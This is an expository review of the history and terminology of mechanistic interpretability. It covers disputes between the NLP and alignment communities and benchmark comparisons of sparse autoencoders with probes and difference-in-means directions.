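These short, irritated posts make several complaints. If a paper omits a citation, earlier researchers lose credit, but its results may still be correct. Repeating an experiment without knowing about improvements to the method is worse. Someone who reinvented probing without the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 could easily mistake a probe that memorises words for a discovery about a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the paper Belinkov criticised omitted earlier work that included improved baselines as well as direct precedents.

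Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, made a similar criticism from within the alignment community. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of Alignment Forum posts from early 2023, he argued that safety researchers were too isolated from the wider field and had reinvented or renamed existing ideas. He also wanted them to judge their methods by how useful they were for practical engineering problems. Casper shared the community's concerns about AI risk, so his criticism is harder to attribute to rivalry between fields.

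One of his examples was research on superposition, which overlaps with older work on disentanglement. In his glossary, Nanda described disentanglement as an attempt to train models whose features are easy to extract, usually by making each neuron represent a single feature. This addresses a problem close to the one the Circuits researchers had called polysemanticity, but Nanda listed disentanglement among the non-mechanistic techniques. The two lines of research do differ, since disentanglement changes how a model is trained, whereas much of the work on superposition tries to understand models after training.

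### The newcomers' side

The separation was partly due to NLP researchers, who were largely absent from the forums where the community discussed its work. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the community's members may have taken this for a lack of interest. Belinkov tried to correct that impression in 2023, writing "We are interested!" and inviting them to submit to BlackboxNLP and the ACL conferences. That year's BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel on mechanistic interpretability to bring the two groups together.

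ACL's rules on preprints were another obstacle. For several years, authors could not post a paper under their own names from a month before the submission deadline until they received a decision. The rule protected anonymous review, but it did not suit people used to sharing results online as soon as they had them. Saxon, who complained about missing engagement, also blamed policies that made it harder for junior researchers to publicise their work. ACL had dropped the restriction by 2024.

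The policy helps explain why the newcomers preferred machine-learning conferences such as ICLR. It doesn't explain why their papers left out earlier research, since the ACL's papers are free online. Nanda put considerable effort into rewriting one of his studies for an academic audience in 2023, but he accepted that the community's growing interest in peer review had not extended to the specialised NLP venues.

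*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that some members of the community also defended their work on its merits, arguing that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Wang and colleagues' study of Mary and John is a good example. The 2020 work on gender bias had identified a small set of important heads and described what three of them attended to. Wang and colleagues went further by sorting their 26 heads into seven classes and giving each class a role.

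They also tested some of those roles. To check whether the three heads that favoured "Mary" copied names, they calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. However, the circuit as a whole failed their hardest tests, and they had not worked out what most of the MLPs contributed. This kind of depth was also not unique to the new community. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues had already explained how individual units of an LSTM keep track of grammatical number. Researchers can also cite earlier work that is less detailed than their own.

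The strongest point in the newcomers' favour is their contribution to the field's growth. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who belong to the older community, credit them with interpretability's new popularity and say its importance is hard to overstate. The newcomers also produced practical tools and teaching materials. Nanda's TransformerLens, for example, is a software library that loads open language models, saves their activations and lets a researcher change them. With this library and a long guide that explained every term, someone with little experience could run an activation-patching experiment.

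This support depended partly on the alignment community's belief that interpretability would reduce the risks from AI. Some members were already questioning that belief in 2023, for example in a LessWrong post titled "Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that if such doubts became the consensus, many researchers might leave and some of the funding could disappear.

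### What citation counts can show

No published study appears to have counted citations between the two communities. The complaints therefore rest on individual cases, though related research offers some clues.

Mosbach and colleagues compiled the largest relevant dataset, with 185,384 papers. It includes papers from ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, the papers they cited, and the papers that cited them. A classifier assigned most of the papers to topics. More than half of the citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from work on other topics. The researchers also compared citation counts for interpretability papers and papers on other subjects from the same year. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper 57.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

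These results show that interpretability research was well known within NLP, so a newcomer who asked almost anyone in that field would have heard of it. They can't show how often newcomers cited that research, because the initial set of papers excluded machine-learning conferences, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Anthropic's articles. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed influential work as a result.

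Their survey does contain evidence of influence in the other direction, with at least some people in NLP using the newcomers' ideas by spring 2024. Some respondents named mechanistic interpretability papers and blog posts among the work that had affected their own research. When discussing influential papers, Mosbach and colleagues mention Anthropic's 2021 description of layers reading from and writing to a "residual stream", as well as the study of Mary and John.

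In 2023, Alon Jacovi used the academic search engine Semantic Scholar to collect a large number of papers on explainable AI and study trends in their citations. He covered explainability in general, though, and did not compare these two communities.

Any count would also need a baseline, because researchers tend to cite their own field. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared citations between NLP, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. Papers in each field cited that field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have if field made no difference. Nearly all citation between fields was well below the rate expected by chance, and NLP was relatively isolated from the other two. The newcomers mostly published at machine-learning conferences, so they might have cited few ACL papers even if they were no more insular than their colleagues.

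A direct test would have to sort papers by their authors' backgrounds, include forum posts, and compare how often each group cited the other's work on the same subject. Papers on activation patching would be a good place to start, because the relevant earlier work is known. But someone would still have to read the papers to tell whether an author had used earlier findings or only cited them.

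## The four-sense taxonomy and the broad cultural sense, 2024

By 2024, specialists were openly asking what "mechanistic" meant. Jacob Andreas, who had joked the year before about people reinventing probing, wrote on Twitter that he still didn't fully understand how mechanistic interpretability differed from non-mechanistic interpretability. He thought the difference might mainly be "the authors' social network". Another user asked whether the term was just a sexier way of saying interpretability. At EACL, a European computational linguistics conference, Michael Hanna presented a tutorial section titled "What is mechanistic interpretability? You're not the only one asking!"

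Saphra and Wiegreffe set out to answer that question in *Mechanistic?*, their paper for the BlackboxNLP workshop in Miami that November. They relied on research papers, beginners' guides, teaching slides, a recorded panel discussion, 16 tweets and their own knowledge of the field. They ran no experiment or survey.

A few clear examples are enough to show that people use the word in four ways, but they are weaker support for claims about how common each use is. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that few researchers still hold to a strict causal definition. They can point to others who had noticed how little the field had to do with causality, but they don't give a count. They also cite a tweet by Yoav Artzi for the view that some of the newcomers' work was "not new", but Artzi said this about an ability of language models, not about research.

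They argue that the word became ambiguous because the field had divided. They think its broadening from the study of causal mechanisms to any study of model internals was hard to avoid. They are less willing to say this of the next step, in which the word went from describing an approach to describing whatever one community produced.

### How the four senses fit together

The narrow technical sense falls within the broad technical one, because finding a causal mechanism between a network's input and output requires describing its internals. The broad technical sense falls within the broad cultural one, because any description of a model's internals is interpretability research. The narrow cultural sense only partly overlaps with the two technical senses. It includes papers that use interventions, papers that use only probes, and papers with no analysis of a model's internals.

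The narrow cultural sense covers "any research" from the community. Read literally, that extends beyond interpretability, since a MATS graduate might write about AI regulation, but Saphra and Wiegreffe presumably mean interpretability research. With that restriction, only seven of the 16 conceivable combinations of the four senses are possible. A work outside interpretability fits none of the senses. A work inside it identifies a causal mechanism, describes internals without identifying one, or does neither. In each case its authors may or may not belong to the community, which gives the other six combinations.

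### Six works under the four senses

Saphra and Wiegreffe don't sort individual papers in a table, but their definitions make it possible to sort the six works below, which include sparse autoencoders and CheckList. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, is a method for testing NLP models through their inputs and outputs. For example, a tester might check that a model that judges film reviews changes its verdict when "good" becomes "not good".

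| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues on induction heads (2022) | Yes, for the copying mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vig and colleagues on gender bias (2020) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meng and colleagues, the ROME paper (2022) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| A plain probe from an alignment programme | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
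| A sparse autoencoder without causal tests | No | Yes | Depends on the authors | Yes |
| CheckList (2020) | No | No | No | Doubtful |

The work by Olsson and colleagues qualifies with a reservation, because their broader claim about in-context learning in large models rested on correlations. Saphra and Wiegreffe think even the copying mechanism fails the stricter rule, which requires a complete path from input to output. But Nanda's glossary lists induction heads as an end-to-end circuit, unlike the curve detectors, whose circuit stops at a neuron. His classification is reasonable for a two-layer model continuing a random repeated sequence, where the two heads account for most of the path from the tokens to the prediction. It is harder to defend for a large model, in which many other components may help to recognise the pattern.

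Vig and colleagues intervened on neurons and attention heads, so their paper fits both technical senses. They traced where the effect of a word like "nurse" travels through GPT-2 without working out an algorithm, but the narrow technical sense requires an explanation of only part of the path. The "no" under narrow cultural reflects the team's ties to NLP. The newer community had adopted the work by 2024, when the organisers of the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML cited it among their examples of activation patching, but the narrow cultural sense depends on who wrote the paper.

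The ROME paper is the hardest to place. Its causal tracing experiments intervene on model internals, whatever one thinks of its editing method. But Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by its lead authors, and the first two here are Kevin Meng and David Bau. Bau had worked on network dissection in image models, so he came from neither the ACL circle nor the alignment forums, but in July 2024 he gave the opening talk at the ICML workshop. The paper therefore falls within the community only if one classifies it by Bau's later associations rather than his earlier work.

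A probe on its own fails the narrow technical definition, but Barez and colleagues write that probes can become mechanistic when researchers use the directions the probes find to intervene on a model. The community's attitude to probes has also changed. Nanda listed probing among the non-mechanistic techniques in 2022, but later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes".

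Saphra and Wiegreffe treat sparse autoencoders much like probes, as a method whose findings still need causal tests. Whether a sparse autoencoder counts as mechanistic interpretability in the narrow cultural sense depends on who trained it.

Whether CheckList counts in the broad cultural sense depends on whether testing a model is a way of interpreting it. CheckList can reveal that a model mishandles negation, but not why. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention it only as an example of what the narrow technical sense excludes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual contrast between behavioural and mechanistic research is misleading, because a model's pattern of errors can help researchers work out which algorithm it uses. They still expect a mechanistic explanation to identify internal components and show that these produce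 the behaviour. CheckList could contribute to such an explanation, but would not be one by itself.

### Why NLP researchers took up the label

The broad cultural sense covers all of these works, except possibly CheckList. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain its spread in a section called "We are all mechanistic now", which opens by asking who wouldn't want to work on mechanistic interpretability. They point out that students need advisors, funders need people to give grants to, and there is free pizza, a reference to the student societies that discussed AI risk over meals.

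By 2024, a professor who had studied language models with probes and interventions since 2018 could keep doing the same research, call it mechanistic, and reach the students, funders and readers interested in mechanistic interpretability. Many applicants were looking for a supervisor in the field, and charities were giving grants for it. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, reported that when he asked people about to start a PhD which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability.

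Researchers could also adopt the label easily. The ICML workshop accepted 93 papers, and it invited tools, tutorials, negative results and anything else that researchers could convincingly argue would advance the field. It also let them submit the same work elsewhere, so an NLP researcher could present a paper there under the mechanistic label and still try to publish it at an established conference.

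Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence for these motives is mostly circumstantial. They cite Rush's poll, which was informal, and a 2024 tweet in which Nanda welcomed the term's use by people who didn't seem to identify with effective altruism. The tweet shows that the term had spread, but not that NLP researchers were using it to get students or money. Some may have adopted it because their work had always met the technical definition, as Vig and colleagues' work had.

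The broad cultural sense had also not replaced the others. The organisers of the ICML workshop asked whether mechanistic interpretability could beat "strong non-mechanistic baselines" such as representation engineering. That approach, from the paper by Zou, Hendrycks and others that Belinkov had criticised in 2023, reads and changes a model's activations, so it meets both the broad technical and broad cultural senses. The organisers must have had a narrower boundary in mind, though they did not define it in those terms.

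### What a shared name can hide

In an appendix, Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the common label may give an impression of unity while hiding a division in the field that leads to duplicated research and limits shared knowledge.

They don't explain how this happens, but literature searches are one likely route. Suppose a student wants to know whether anyone has tested how a language model stores tense. When the two communities had different names, a careful student might have realised that there were two literatures to search. If "mechanistic interpretability" seems to cover the whole field, the student may search for that phrase, find plenty of papers and stop, missing studies from 2019 that use the words "probing" or "diagnostic classifier".

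The survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, by Bianka Kowalska and Halina Kwaśnicka, shows how much such a search can miss. They searched Web of Science, a large database of academic papers, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024. A search for "interpretable machine learning" found 960 from that year. Many of the 960 would not count as mechanistic in either technical sense, but 23 is clearly too low, given that one workshop had accepted 93 papers that summer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that some researchers who do this kind of work don't know or use the term, and that much of the community's output is on blogs and forums that databases don't index.

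These figures make the worry plausible, but they don't show that the shared name has made things worse. Most of the cases of reinvention that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite date from 2023, when NLP researchers were only starting to adopt the label. They don't identify an experiment that someone repeated because of the label. A common name may also help by bringing researchers together. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that NLP researchers were speaking at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and that some academics connected to the newer community were promoting tools from linguistics and cognitive science.

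NLP researchers still drew more often on linguistics and automata theory, the mathematical study of simple abstract machines. The newer community concentrated on circuits, how models change during training, and Anthropic's recent publications. Groups with different interests can work side by side without wasting effort, but they do waste it when they study the same thing without reading each other's work.

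### "Faithful" and "feature"

Saphra and Wiegreffe compare several earlier arguments over words among interpretability researchers. The argument over "faithful" was fairly manageable. After the 2019 dispute about attention, researchers began to separate faithful explanations from merely plausible ones, and an author can now state which kind they are offering.

"Feature" has been more troublesome. In older machine-learning usage, features are the numbers that represent a piece of data, whether a person designed them or a network learned them. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders use the word for single concepts they extract from activations. Nanda's glossary defines a feature as a property of the input, calls this a "fuzzy and non-rigorous idea", and adds that people normally reserve the word for properties the model represents internally.

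Williams and colleagues trace part of the confusion to a failure to separate, as philosophers do, the content of a representation (what it stands for) from its vehicle (the part of the system that carries it). When a model processes "The keys to the cabinet", the "plural feature" could mean the fact that "keys" is plural, which is the content, or the direction in the activations that encodes this fact, which is the vehicle. Researchers who ask which features a model has learned may want a list of contents, while those who ask whether features are single neurons are asking about vehicles.

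Saphra and Wiegreffe think the word "mechanistic" poses a different kind of problem because it marks membership in a group. Distinguishing faithful from plausible explanations settled much of a disagreement, but defining "mechanistic" more carefully would not get two communities to read each other's papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe also write that researchers usually resolve disputes over terms by talking in shared venues, which didn't happen here.

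The history of "feature" makes that contrast look less sharp, because the word's meaning also varies partly by community. Its sparse-autoencoder sense comes from the newer one. Williams and colleagues still found inconsistent usage in 2025, two years after the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, so shared venues may help but don't guarantee an agreed vocabulary.

### Who counts as a member?

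The weakest part of the taxonomy is its test for community membership, which Saphra and Wiegreffe give in a footnote. They assign a paper to the mechanistic community based on how its lead authors entered the field, and to the NLP community based on those authors' ties to ACL research. A reader can see the authors' names and employers in the paper, but not how they came to the subject or whom they talk to.

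The same footnote provides a partial remedy. Most of the papers that Saphra and Wiegreffe assign to the newer community either use the label or appeared at that community's venues, and anyone can check this. But these clues become less reliable as NLP researchers adopt the label and submit to the same workshops, a trend Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

The test also combines how people entered the field, which is fixed, with their ties, which can change, so some people meet both conditions. Nanda came to the field through Anthropic, and in 2023 he was the lead author of a paper at BlackboxNLP. Atticus Geiger introduced interchange interventions at BlackboxNLP in 2020 and helped organise the ICML workshop in 2024. In the dispute over interpretability illusions, he co-wrote both the reply to Makelov and colleagues and the conference version of the paper that the reply criticised.

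Other researchers meet neither condition. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), a paper from biology, applies sparse autoencoders to antibody language models and uses the resulting features to steer what the models generate. It would count in the broad technical sense, and perhaps in the narrow one because steering is an intervention, but the two-community scheme does not cover its authors.

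When Saphra and Wiegreffe presented the paper, they asked audience members to raise a hand if they identified with the NLP community, and then asked the same about the mechanistic one. Their slides also describe the narrow cultural sense in terms of researchers who identify themselves as doing mechanistic interpretability. Self-identification is easier to apply than a test based on background, but it can give a different answer. A computational linguist who starts calling her probes mechanistic would count by self-identification but not by background. If enough of her colleagues do the same, the narrow cultural sense becomes the broad one, even though no one has changed methods.

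### A history from one side

Both authors belong to the older community. Brubaker (2025) reports in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that Saphra has worked on interpretability for over a decade, and Wiegreffe took part in the 2019 debate on attention. Belinkov, whose complaint they quote, was an editor of the volume in which the paper appeared.

They consulted the other side, and they thank Olah and Nanda, among others, for discussion and feedback. They got permission from everyone whose tweets they cited. Saphra had also been a panelist at the ICML workshop that July.

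Even so, their selection of evidence favours the older community. Six of the 16 tweets say or suggest that the newcomers' findings were not new or that they had overlooked earlier research. Four are from Olah and Nanda, but these explain where the term came from, welcome the field's growth, or describe the effort of preparing a paper for peer review, without answering that criticism. A historian from the Circuits team would probably have said more about what the newcomers added. This slant is a reason for caution about the paper's account of who reinvented what. It matters much less for the two technical senses, because anyone can check whether a study reports an intervention.

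The paper is also mainly about language. It traces the term to computer vision but largely leaves that field aside afterwards, and it mentions neuroscience mostly as a contrast, since researchers can intervene on a network far more rigorously than on a human brain. The ICML organisers took a wider view. They asked how well the field's methods carried over to audio, video and protein folding, and gave examples of discoveries that artificial and biological networks share. One example is neurons that respond to the boundary between fine and coarse patterns, which researchers found in image models in 2021 and in animals' brains in 2023.

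Saphra and Wiegreffe could fairly reply that they were explaining a conflict within language research, and their fourth definition says "especially" language models. The technical senses apply to vision unchanged. The narrow cultural sense is less useful there, because "not from the mechanistic community" groups vision researchers with neuroscientists and computational linguists, who may have little in common.

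### Does context settle the meaning?

Researchers can usually make clear in a paper which sense of "mechanistic interpretability" they mean. In a footnote, Williams and colleagues cite Saphra and Wiegreffe, acknowledge that some people use the term for a particular community, and state that they will include earlier and parallel work in NLP and vision. In the main text, they say they mean explanations in terms of causal mechanisms. Readers therefore know that they are using something close to the narrow technical sense, regardless of who did the research. Saphra and Wiegreffe similarly advised in their talk that researchers can still be precise about technical methods.

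Context helps less when a reader sees the label without the methods, as in a funding call or a list of search results. It can also fail with older writing. *What did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, warns newcomers that the term once meant reverse engineering a network and now means any use of its internals to understand or predict its behaviour. A reader could mistake an old claim that "mech interp" would detect a deceptive model for a claim about probes, when the writer meant a far more complete understanding of the network. One commenter was surprised that people applied the term to probes at all, and another recommended *Mechanistic?* to everyone entering the field.

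Later writers have used the paper more for its history than for its four definitions, and not always accurately. *Unboxing the Black Box*, by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, cites it for the claim that the two communities shared the goal of AI safety, but Saphra and Wiegreffe list the shared motives as social responsibility, curiosity and better tools, and associate concern about catastrophic risk with the alignment community. *Unboxing the Black Box* also describes the NLP community as a response to advanced transformer models, although Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to work on LSTMs in 2016. A Substack summary, *what is mechanistic interpretability*, is closer to the original. It describes the term as a signal of which community someone is in, and says that embracing the label can be useful. Others have cited the paper as a reason to propose their own stricter definition, as *A Mathematical Philosophy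 of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does.

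## Sparse autoencoders compared with older methods, 2023 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023 as a way to address a problem the Circuits team had found in image models, where one neuron could respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. By 2025, researchers were testing them against probes and other older tools on the same models and data. The results are more informative about the methods than any argument over which of them count as mechanistic.

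### Four concepts in three numbers

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations recorded from a language model, whose weights stay fixed. They assume that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, but that only a few of those concepts matter at any point in a text. They therefore train the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions in activation space.

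Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's activations have only three numbers and the dictionary has four entries:

| Entry | Direction in the dictionary | Encoder weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Car | (1, 0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |
| Tree | (0, 1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Music | (−1, −1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |

The first number goes up for both cats and cars, so it is ambiguous by itself. Now the model produces the activation (2.2, 0, 2):

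1. The encoder gives each entry a strength. It multiplies the three numbers by the entry's encoder weights, adds up the results, adds a constant (here −0.1), and replaces anything negative with zero. For "car" this is 0.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 2. The other three entries come out at zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up, which gives 2 × (1, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 2).
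3. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences from the original, 0.2² = 0.04.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary, over a very large number of activations, to reduce this total:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sum of the strengths

With λ = 0.5, the loss here is 0.04 + 1 = 1.04. Using "car" at 2.1 and "cat" at 0.1 would halve the error to 0.02 but raise the penalty to 1.1, giving a loss of 1.12. The penalty pushes the autoencoder towards the simpler description, "car" alone. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries.

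Nobody chooses the entries in advance. Researchers label them afterwards, usually by asking another language model to describe the texts that activate each one. These labels can be wrong: in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an entry that picked out Italian places almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Their largest dictionary had about a million entries.

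### From the visual cortex to language models

Sparse dictionary learning is much older than its use on language models. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a sparse dictionary for small patches of natural photographs. Its entries looked like short edges at various angles, similar to the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

NLP researchers applied the idea to word vectors. In 2018 a system called SPINE used a sparse autoencoder to turn them into longer vectors whose individual dimensions were easier to interpret. In the same year Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to separate the senses of words such as "tie", whose single vector mixes clothing with drawn matches. Zeyu Yun and colleagues extended the idea to transformer activations in 2021.

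Two groups brought the method to the mechanistic interpretability community in autumn 2023, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and the other by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Bricken's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Cunningham and colleagues cited later work by Olshausen and Field, as well as Yun's study of transformers.

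The newer community acknowledged this ancestry. Kantamneni and colleagues, who did their research at MATS, begin their paper by crediting Arora's and Yun's studies. Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of sparse coding, which they trace back to Olshausen and Field.

### Why the simplest rivals matter

The product of all this training is a set of directions. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can get a direction for it much more cheaply. One way is to train a linear probe. Another is to take a difference in means:

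direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

In the three-number model, suppose the activations average (2.2, 0.2, 2) on texts about cars and (0.2, 0.2, 0) on other texts. The difference is (2, 0, 2), which points the same way as the dictionary's entry for "car". To detect cars in a new text, the researcher multiplies each number in its activation by the matching number in this direction and adds up the results. To steer the model towards cars, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model writes.

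Probes and differences in means are the natural baselines for a sparse autoencoder because they also find directions in the same activations, using only a few dozen labelled examples and very little computing. If an autoencoder has found the concepts that a model actually uses, its directions should do at least as well as these baselines.

### Detecting and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with older methods on two of Google's Gemma models, using activations from two layers of each. For each layer, the researchers drew 500 concepts from the labels in a published sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so the autoencoder had an entry for every concept tested.

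The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 short texts, half of which expressed it. The detection test also included harder texts that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, a language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

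| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

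The autoencoder did far worse at detection than a classifier that only counts words. The classifier had some unfair advantage, because language models wrote the texts and tend to repeat themselves in recognisable ways. But the last row shows that poor descriptions of the autoencoder's entries caused much of the gap. When Wu and colleagues chose the best entry using the labelled texts instead of the descriptions, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917.

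With better selection, the steering score fell slightly. The gap between detection and steering was even wider for the linear probe, which nearly matched the best method at detection but was worse than the autoencoder at steering. A direction that separates texts about the Golden Gate Bridge from other texts does not necessarily make a model write about the bridge. Prompting, which requires no access to the model's internals, was the best method for steering.

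In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can steer nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels the dictionary entries. This suggests that the dictionaries contained better steering directions than Wu and colleagues had found. But using supervision gives up much of the method's original appeal, which was that it needed no labelled examples.

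### Probing when data is scarce

A defender of sparse autoencoders could reply that simple methods work well when there are plenty of clean examples, and that a dictionary of meaningful concepts should help most when examples are few or unreliable, because it narrows what a probe has to search through. Kantamneni and colleagues designed their study to test this possibility.

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" uses 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. For each task, it runs Gemma-2-9B's activations through a sparse autoencoder, selects up to 128 entries whose strengths differ most between the two classes, and trains a linear probe on them. It compares these probes with five standard classifiers that work on the raw activations.

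With many methods and settings to choose from, a researcher can always find a few tasks on which the new method wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, then tested it on new data. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the options. When data was plentiful and balanced, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without these probes.

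They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples and by making one class as rare as 5%. Neither change gave the autoencoder a meaningful advantage on average. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. This made the validation data unreliable too, so for that test they compared an autoencoder probe directly with ordinary logistic regression, and the autoencoder still didn't help.

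The researchers also tried eight tasks in which the new data differed from the training data. One autoencoder entry detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the score dropped to 0.64 because the entry did not respond to the French phrase at all. The entry depended on the English wording, which a label such as "mentions of living rooms" does not indicate.

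Anthropic had reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes were slightly better than the alternative. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that their results differ because Anthropic used a single dataset and its baseline may have been too weak. Their own autoencoder probes, which used only the last token of a text, beat the baselines on just 2.2% of tasks. When the probes used each entry's highest value anywhere in the text, as Anthropic's had, the figure rose to 19.6%, but the baselines were still limited to the last token. When the baselines could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

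Nanda, who had once classed probing as non-mechanistic, was the senior author of this study, in which it usually beat the community's best-known method.

### Swapping the contents of a dictionary

Detection provides only correlational evidence, and steering scores depend partly on how well a model writes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, instead tested the causal role of individual features. The team included Wiegreffe, Belinkov and Bau, and so drew on both NLP and vision research.

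One of their tasks used multiple-choice science questions to test the hypothesis that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer to one question is D, the fourth option, and the right answer to a second question is Q, the second of four options labeled P, Q, R and S. The researcher takes some features from the model's run on the second question and inserts them into its run on the first. The model should now answer B if those features store the position, or Q if they store the letter.

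All the methods in the table used the same activations from Gemma-2-2B. The figures are the percentage of swaps that gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers.

| What the researchers swapped | Position | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Directions found by distributed alignment search | 76 | 88 |
| Selected numbers from the raw activation | 63 | 82 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder entries | 54 | 70 |
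| The whole activation | 43 | 63 |

Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it builds its directions by training on the swaps it has to get right. Mueller and colleagues found its success unsurprising and treat it as a target for the other methods. The comparison between the middle two rows is fairer because both used the same procedure to select what to swap. The raw activation did better than the dictionary.

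The gap was smaller in other tasks. For identifying a city's continent, the raw activations scored 66 and the autoencoder 64. For carrying a one in addition, every method scored at about chance on this model, which may not use such a step. The benchmark provides no evidence that the autoencoder's features match these variables better than the raw activations they were meant to improve on.

### Known and unknown concepts

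Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced in March 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, as part of a wider change of strategy. The team had tested ways to detect harmful requests to a chat model. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes on autoencoder entries, including on kinds of request absent from the training data.

Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues responded to the negative results later that year in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. In each of the tests above, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Researchers can compute a difference in means only for a concept they have already thought of, but a dictionary may contain entries for concepts they haven't. Wu and colleagues made the same distinction in *AxBench*.

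Kantamneni and colleagues report some evidence for this defence, though they draw a different lesson from it. One entry responded to ungrammatical sentences in a well-known dataset, including many labelled as grammatical, and those labels were often wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from the original label for 25% of them. In another dataset, an entry that responded mainly to full stops could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing fairly well. The researchers found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space.

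In both cases they later reached the same conclusion with logistic regression, so they do not count either as an advantage for the autoencoder. But they made both discoveries with the autoencoder, and a stray full stop is easier to find with another method once you know it is there. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and a benchmark for unknown concepts would be hard to build because whoever wrote it would have to know the answers.

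Discovery also requires some confidence that a dictionary entry reflects the model rather than how the autoencoder was trained. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 guide for general readers, reports that different teams produced different dictionaries for the same model, and that features were often vaguer than their labels. Research still continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 includes a new kind of sparse autoencoder from its fellowship programme.

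### Did neurons need untangling?

The case for sparse autoencoders began with the claim that single neurons were too muddled to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenged that claim, finding that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as those learned by sparse autoencoders.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is either a neuron's positive activations or its negative ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing.

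Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now thinks he and his co-authors misread the cat-and-car neuron. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he believes the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, which cat faces, fox faces and the fronts of cars share. He also withdraws the essay's example of superposition, in which the network seemed to spread a car feature across neurons for dogs. Nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons, so he no longer thinks it stored anything.

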